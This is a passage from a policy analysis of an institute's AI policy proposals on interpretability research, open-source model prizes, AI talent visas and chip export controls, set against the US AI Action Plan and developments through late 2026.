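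It is hard to tell whether CAISI's work has changed any decision. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and restored them on 1 July. CAISI is part of that department, but this doesn't prove that its tests informed the decision. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, which somewhat resembles the direct access to decision-makers that the Institute had asked for. Some observers hope the arrangement will bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. The Institute's proposal had the same weakness, since a team that works on demand for political leaders needs some protection when its results are unwelcome.

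### Research that companies neglect

The Institute wanted public money for research on reliability and security because companies spend much less on it than on new capabilities. It thought the military especially needed this research, since armed forces can't rely on a system that behaves unpredictably in new conditions.

The Institute wanted an interpretability project as ambitious as the Human Genome Project to map how models process information. Defense and intelligence agencies would describe what they needed to know about a model. The government would then offer prizes for new techniques, such as ways to find the circuits in a network that perform a particular task, or promise in advance to buy any solution that met its criteria. A purchase promise guarantees successful researchers a customer and costs taxpayers little if nobody succeeds.

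But prizes and purchase commitments need a clear definition of success, as the Institute acknowledged in its case for prizes. Interpretability researchers have no agreed test for whether they have understood a model, whereas genome researchers knew what a complete sequence looked like. A convincing explanation of one behavior may also miss the circuit that matters. A prize for a narrow task, such as finding a backdoor planted by the organizers, would be easier to judge.

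The Action Plan partly adopted this. It calls for DARPA to lead a technology program on AI interpretability, control and robustness, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also promises to prioritize these topics in the next national AI research plan and proposes a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. Putting a defense agency in charge matches the Institute's idea, but the Action Plan sets no budget, size or deadline for the program and includes no prizes or purchase commitments. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable, again only if Congress provides the money.

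Formal verification is absent from the plan. A proof that a program meets its specification rules out whole classes of bugs, instead of leaving people to find and patch them one by one. The work is extremely slow by hand. The Institute's example was seL4, the core of an operating system, which took five years to verify even though it has only about 10,000 lines of code. It hoped that AI could make such proofs cheap enough for power grids and weapons systems, and asked the Defense Department, DARPA and the National Science Foundation to fund three things:

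- datasets that match old code and its documentation with formal specifications and proofs
- methods for verifying existing systems without rebuilding them
- trials in defense and critical infrastructure

A single utility has little reason to pay for datasets and methods that every other utility could then use. The Action Plan acknowledges that many infrastructure owners have little money, but it offers them AI tools for cyber defense and better sharing of information about vulnerabilities. These help people fix bugs faster, but they don't guarantee that a program has none left.

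The Institute's case has become stronger since March 2025, because AI has become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. Writing the specification may now be harder than proving that the software meets it. Old software often lacks a precise specification, and a proof guarantees only what the specification contains. The Institute's proposed datasets of specifications therefore look more useful today than another effort to improve the proving. A proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly, so a verified program could still leak secrets through a badly protected chip.

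### Prizes and hosting for open-source models

The Institute wanted American open-source models to be the usual choice for governments and infrastructure companies, which often need to run a model on their own machines. In the month before its response, people downloaded Meta's models about 30 million times and DeepSeek's about 15 million times from Hugging Face, the main online library of AI models. The Institute warned that Chinese developers were catching up, and as of late 2026 the best open models are Chinese.

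The Institute wanted federal agencies to offer prizes for open models with scientific uses, such as drug discovery and materials science, where the market may be too small to attract a company. Agencies can already offer prizes under the America COMPETES Act of 2010, and they could restrict these to Americans and require winners to publish their models. The Institute cited the Vesuvius Challenge, which produced an open-source model that reads carbonized ancient scrolls from scans.

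The Institute also wanted a prize for reliable general-purpose models, but this proposal is less convincing. Entrants would have to prove that their models had no backdoors, but the Institute admits that nobody can reliably detect them. They would also have to show that a model had little potential for misuse even after release, when anyone could modify it. The judges couldn't award such a prize with confidence until interpretability research had made a lot more progress.

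A startup or academic who publishes a niche model may not have enough users to justify the cost of keeping servers running for it. Under the hosting proposal, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) could spread that cost by running many such models at once, free or at a subsidized price. This would make it easier to try an American model, but wouldn't keep users from switching to a better Chinese one later.

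The Action Plan partly adopted both recommendations. It supports leading American open models and calls for expanding NAIRR, improving the market for renting computing power, and helping small businesses adopt open models, but it includes neither the prizes nor free hosting. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the foundation launched a center in September 2026 to widen researchers' access to computing and other resources. In June, the House science committee had voted 29–0 to put NAIRR into law. Both steps help people develop AI rather than run their finished models for the public.

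### Visas for AI talent

Only the government can admit foreign AI researchers to the country, however well companies pay them. The Institute noted that most AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad, and that immigrants founded 66% of the top AI startups. Of those founders, 72% had first arrived on student visas.

Several of the Institute's twelve measures would speed up existing procedures. It proposed adding AI jobs to Schedule A, a list of occupations with recognized shortages, so that employers could sponsor a green card without first testing whether American workers were available. Other measures would let AI researchers renew their visas without leaving the country and let startup founders pay for faster processing. To make the O-1 visa, for people with extraordinary ability, more attractive, the Institute proposed clear standards for AI work, confirmation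 that holders may seek permanent residence, and permission for their spouses to work. It also proposed a recruitment program modeled on Project Paperclip, which brought German scientists to the United States after the Second World War.

The Action Plan includes none of this and concentrates on training American workers and recruiting AI researchers into federal agencies. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment, initially for 12 months, on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled professionals. Immigration officials later clarified that the payment doesn't apply to people who change their status inside the United States, which exempts many foreign graduates of American universities. A large AI company can afford the payment for a top researcher, but a startup that recruits abroad may not be able to. The payment doesn't apply to O-1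 visas, so clearer O-1 rules would probably help such startups more now than when the Institute proposed them.

The government still needs experts of its own. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and to start setting up a reserve of outside AI specialists they could call on for national security work. Neither measure makes it easier for foreign researchers to move to the United States.

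## Keeping advanced chips out of China

Export controls are meant to slow China's AI development by limiting its supply of advanced chips. The Institute considered access to these chips the largest American advantage in AI. It quoted Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, as saying that the company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips". The Institute's last three recommendations were meant to make the controls harder to evade without making them more expensive for American companies. The Action Plan partly adopted conditional export controls but left out the limit on inference chips and the extra money for the Bureau of Industry and Security.

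### Looser rules for chips that are harder to smuggle

Since October 2022, the United States has banned sales of a growing range of high-end chips to China. A blanket ban covers every chip above a performance limit, whatever security features the chip has. If officials discover large-scale smuggling, they usually widen the ban. Under conditional export controls, BIS would still widen the ban but exempt chips with features that hinder smuggling or misuse. A chipmaker that added these features could sell in more places than its rivals, so it would have a commercial reason to develop them. The Institute noted that a 2018 law already lets BIS attach conditions to licenses.

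IFP criticized blanket bans more strongly in its filed response than on its website. In the filing, IFP wrote that "they come at a cost", because they weaken American companies in restricted markets and encourage foreign customers to design American parts out of their products. On the website, IFP wrote only that the approach "could come at a cost" and dropped the sentence about designing out American parts. But the website version adds a precedent, the best example of the alternative to bans, that was missing from the filing OSTP received.

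The precedent is a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a high standard. Consultants advised companies to meet the standard because it simplified compliance. The government later added the same exemption to its export rules for military technology, and the major American cloud providers now advertise that they comply. So companies will adopt a security measure if it saves them enough paperwork. Encryption was an easy case, though, because it also protects the customer's privacy. Customers may prefer chips without a location feature because it reports on them.

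The Institute wanted the government to start by addressing a license exception called Low Processing Performance. It was part of the "diffusion rule", which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to limit large chip sales to most of the world. Big buyers had to pass strict checks, but the exception let a company import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a license. The rule set no limit per country on these small orders. A smuggler could therefore register 60 shell companies in Malaysia or Singapore, order 1,700 chips for each and end up with 102,000, as many as the largest data centers then under construction would hold.

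To close the loophole, BIS would list the countries it suspected of being smuggling hotspots and sharply lower the number of chips a company there could import unconditionally. The company could still get the full 1,700 if the additional chips had a feature such as geolocation. The Institute didn't propose a figure for the lower cap. If the cap were 100, for example, the same 60 shell companies could get only 6,000 chips without such a feature, and a smuggler would need 1,000 companies to get 100,000.

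The Institute hoped that BIS could later reward other features, such as limits on the connections between chips that would make them less useful for training, and offline licensing, which requires a chip to have a valid license to keep working. It also insisted that the features contain no "kill switches", though customers may see offline licensing as similar, because a chip stops working when its license expires.

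The Trump administration rescinded the diffusion rule in May 2025 (CNAS, 2025). This made the exception irrelevant but made the smuggling problem worse. Companies in Malaysia and Singapore no longer faced a general license requirement or a cap, so they could order as many chips as they could afford, provided the seller had no reason to think the chips would go on to China.

BIS first restricted these sales on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. This group resembles the Institute's list of suspect countries. But the rule exempts only buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company. It has no exemption for chips with location features, so a Malaysian company can't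 avoid the license requirement by choosing a chip that is easier to trace.

The same rule also covers a route that the Institute's response had not addressed, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data center in another country without importing chips. The newsletter Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* pointed out in 2025 that the plan ignored this route too. Exporters now need a license for chips going to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the operators must also identify their end users. Location checks can't detect this use, because the chips are where the seller said they would be.

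### Why memory bandwidth matters

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It does far fewer calculations per second than the H100, which kept it below the limits in US export rules, but it has faster memory.

Memory speed is important for inference, the running of a trained model. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and for a single user this usually takes longer than the calculations. The chip's memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second, therefore limits how fast the model can generate text. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4 terabytes per second can generate at most about 57 tokens per second, because it has to read all the weights for each one.

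The bandwidth figures below come from the Institute's response. The last column divides them by 70 gigabytes.

| Chip or limit | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Maximum tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese chip in March 2025 | 1.6 | 23 |
| The Institute's proposed limit | 2.0 | 29 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 48 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 57 |

The Institute wrote that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which is almost exactly the difference in their memory bandwidth. The advantage shrinks or disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the weights once and use them for every user's next token. Calculation speed then becomes the main limit, and the H100 calculates much faster.

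The Institute gave two reasons why inference chips had become more important. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 improve their answers by writing out long chains of thought, which takes a lot of inference, and developers use existing models to write training data for new ones. A country with plenty of inference chips can therefore serve more users and also speed up some of its AI development.

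The Institute proposed controlling any data center chip that is packaged with high-bandwidth memory and reads more than 2 terabytes per second. The limit is slightly above what China's best chip offered, so Chinese buyers would lose only chips that were better than their own. BIS would have to revise the number as Chinese chips improved, or it would ban sales of chips that Chinese companies could replace at home.

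### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025, less than a month after the Institute's response, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed of communication with other chips. The memory bandwidth criterion fits the Institute's argument, but it would be hard to credit the Institute with the decision. Officials set the threshold at the H20's own performance, not at the distinctive figure of 2 terabytes per second, and other respondents had also asked for controls on the H20.

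The restriction lasted three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The administration reversed it in July, shortly before publishing the Action Plan, so the plan's omission of inference chips matched the administration's policy at the time. In August, Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell these chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025) contrasted this deal with the plan's stricter language on enforcement.

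Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The H200's memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second, more than twice the Institute's proposed limit. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licenses case by case for chips with less than 6.5 terabytes per second of bandwidth and limited processing power. It set conditions on testing, quantities and customers, whereas the Institute had wanted to favor chips with features that hinder smuggling or misuse.

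Companies applied to send China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved total is more than eight times the number in the Institute's smuggling example. It included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses.

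Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than the US has licensed. The licenses date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). One reason was that the Chinese government required its own import licenses. It let the first H200s through in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of the chips each company could buy had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

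Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the revenue funds American companies' research and that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and software. They say a ban would leave the chip market in the world's second-largest economy to Chinese chipmakers, who could then compete abroad. The filed version of the Institute's response made a similar argument against blanket bans. Opponents reply that Chinese developers are short of computing power, as Liang said, so each good chip helps them compete with American developers.

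The events of 2026 weaken the argument about dependence. The United States offered the chips, but the Chinese government restricted imports and Chinese chipmakers gained much of the market. Supporters of the argument could answer that Beijing had learned from years of American bans not to rely on American suppliers. Even if they are right, a few licenses probably won't restore Beijing's trust, and China can use the imported chips while it builds up its own industry.

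By November 2026, the administration was divided over chip sales to China. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick had stalled them. A few days later, BIS released its rule on remote access. In the announcement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which suggests that the White House had bypassed the Commerce Department. The rule mainly closes indirect routes to American chips. Direct sales of the H200 still depend on how BIS handles license applications.

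### Money and enforcement

The Institute called BIS "chronically underfunded" and pointed to a single shipment of smuggled chips that was worth almost twice the bureau's enforcement budget. BIS had asked for an additional $32 million for fiscal year 2025, about a quarter of the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The Institute wanted Congress to provide it, and suggested three other ways to strengthen enforcement:

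- **License fees.** BIS could charge exporters for some applications, such as those under an exception for less powerful AI chips that requires a review of every shipment. But a bureau that depends on fees from exporters may become reluctant to turn them away.
- **Whistleblower rewards.** BIS could keep part of the fines it collects and pay people who report large smuggling operations, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. Employees of distributors and data centers often know things that an inspector would take months to find out.
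- **Private lawsuits.** People could sue companies that break the export rules and keep part of the penalty, as they can under the False Claims Act when someone defrauds the government. This would work better against American sellers than against foreign shell companies, which a US court can't easily reach.

The Action Plan includes none of these recommendations and provides no money for BIS. The White House wanted the Commerce Department to work with intelligence officials to find where smugglers were diverting chips, and to check on more end users in risky countries, especially those where BIS has no export control officer. These are sensible ways to enforce the rules, but they give an understaffed bureau more to do.

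Congress separately raised BIS's budget from $191 million to $235 million for fiscal year 2026, a larger increase than the Institute had supported. The budget is still small compared with the trade that BIS has to police. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report. That is more than ten times BIS's annual budget. In 2025, senators also proposed whistleblower rewards in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act.

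More money wouldn't help much if the bureau's leaders preferred to approve sales. Kessler pressed staff to clear H200 exports to China faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The House committee said some of Nvidia's applications relied on companies that might be fronts for smugglers. A larger staff could investigate such companies more thoroughly, but only if managers gave them the time.

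### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Action Plan comes closest to the Institute's conditional controls where it directs agencies to "explore" using location verification to check that advanced chips are not in "countries of concern". The aim is the same, but the plan offers no exemption in return, so a chipmaker that adds a location feature bears the cost without getting easier access to foreign markets.

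The plan also calls for controls on the components of chipmaking machines, which the Institute had not requested. The United States and its allies already restricted the main machines but left many of the parts inside them unrestricted. Any chip ban gives Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips, and controls on these parts will make that harder.

A trusted server can estimate a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which proves that the reply came from that chip. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the round trip was at most about 2,000 kilometers and the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer.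 The method is too imprecise to identify a building. It also fails if someone can extract the key, so the Institute also wanted research on tamper-resistant hardware.

Chipmakers have objected to a legal requirement for chip tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The industry also fears losing foreign customers. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirement, said that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia in private, its representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request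 for comment.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could show which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This makes it harder to argue that location checks are infeasible. But a tool for customers who want to track their own chips is of little use against smugglers. Officials would need a check that the owner can't switch off or falsify.

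On the fear of lost sales, three companies that develop security technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that reliable location checks would speed up export approvals and open new markets. The Institute makes the same argument for conditional controls. The companies would profit if the checks were required, as their letter acknowledged, and approvals would speed up only if BIS decided to reward the checks.

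The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department a year from passage to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), whose author has no legal training, examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would let the department choose among several mechanisms, including location signals, periodic inspections of the buyer's site, and declarations by the companies themselves. Rehman points out that inspectors need to arrive unannounced, because an owner who knows the date can hide the evidence. If the department chose inspections or declarations, which are easier than location signals, the law might do little to encourage chips with built-in location features.

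In early December 2026, lawmakers were still negotiating the Chip Security Act, one of three chip measures they might add to the annual defense bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress almost always passes the defense bill, so the act is most likely to become law if the final text includes it.
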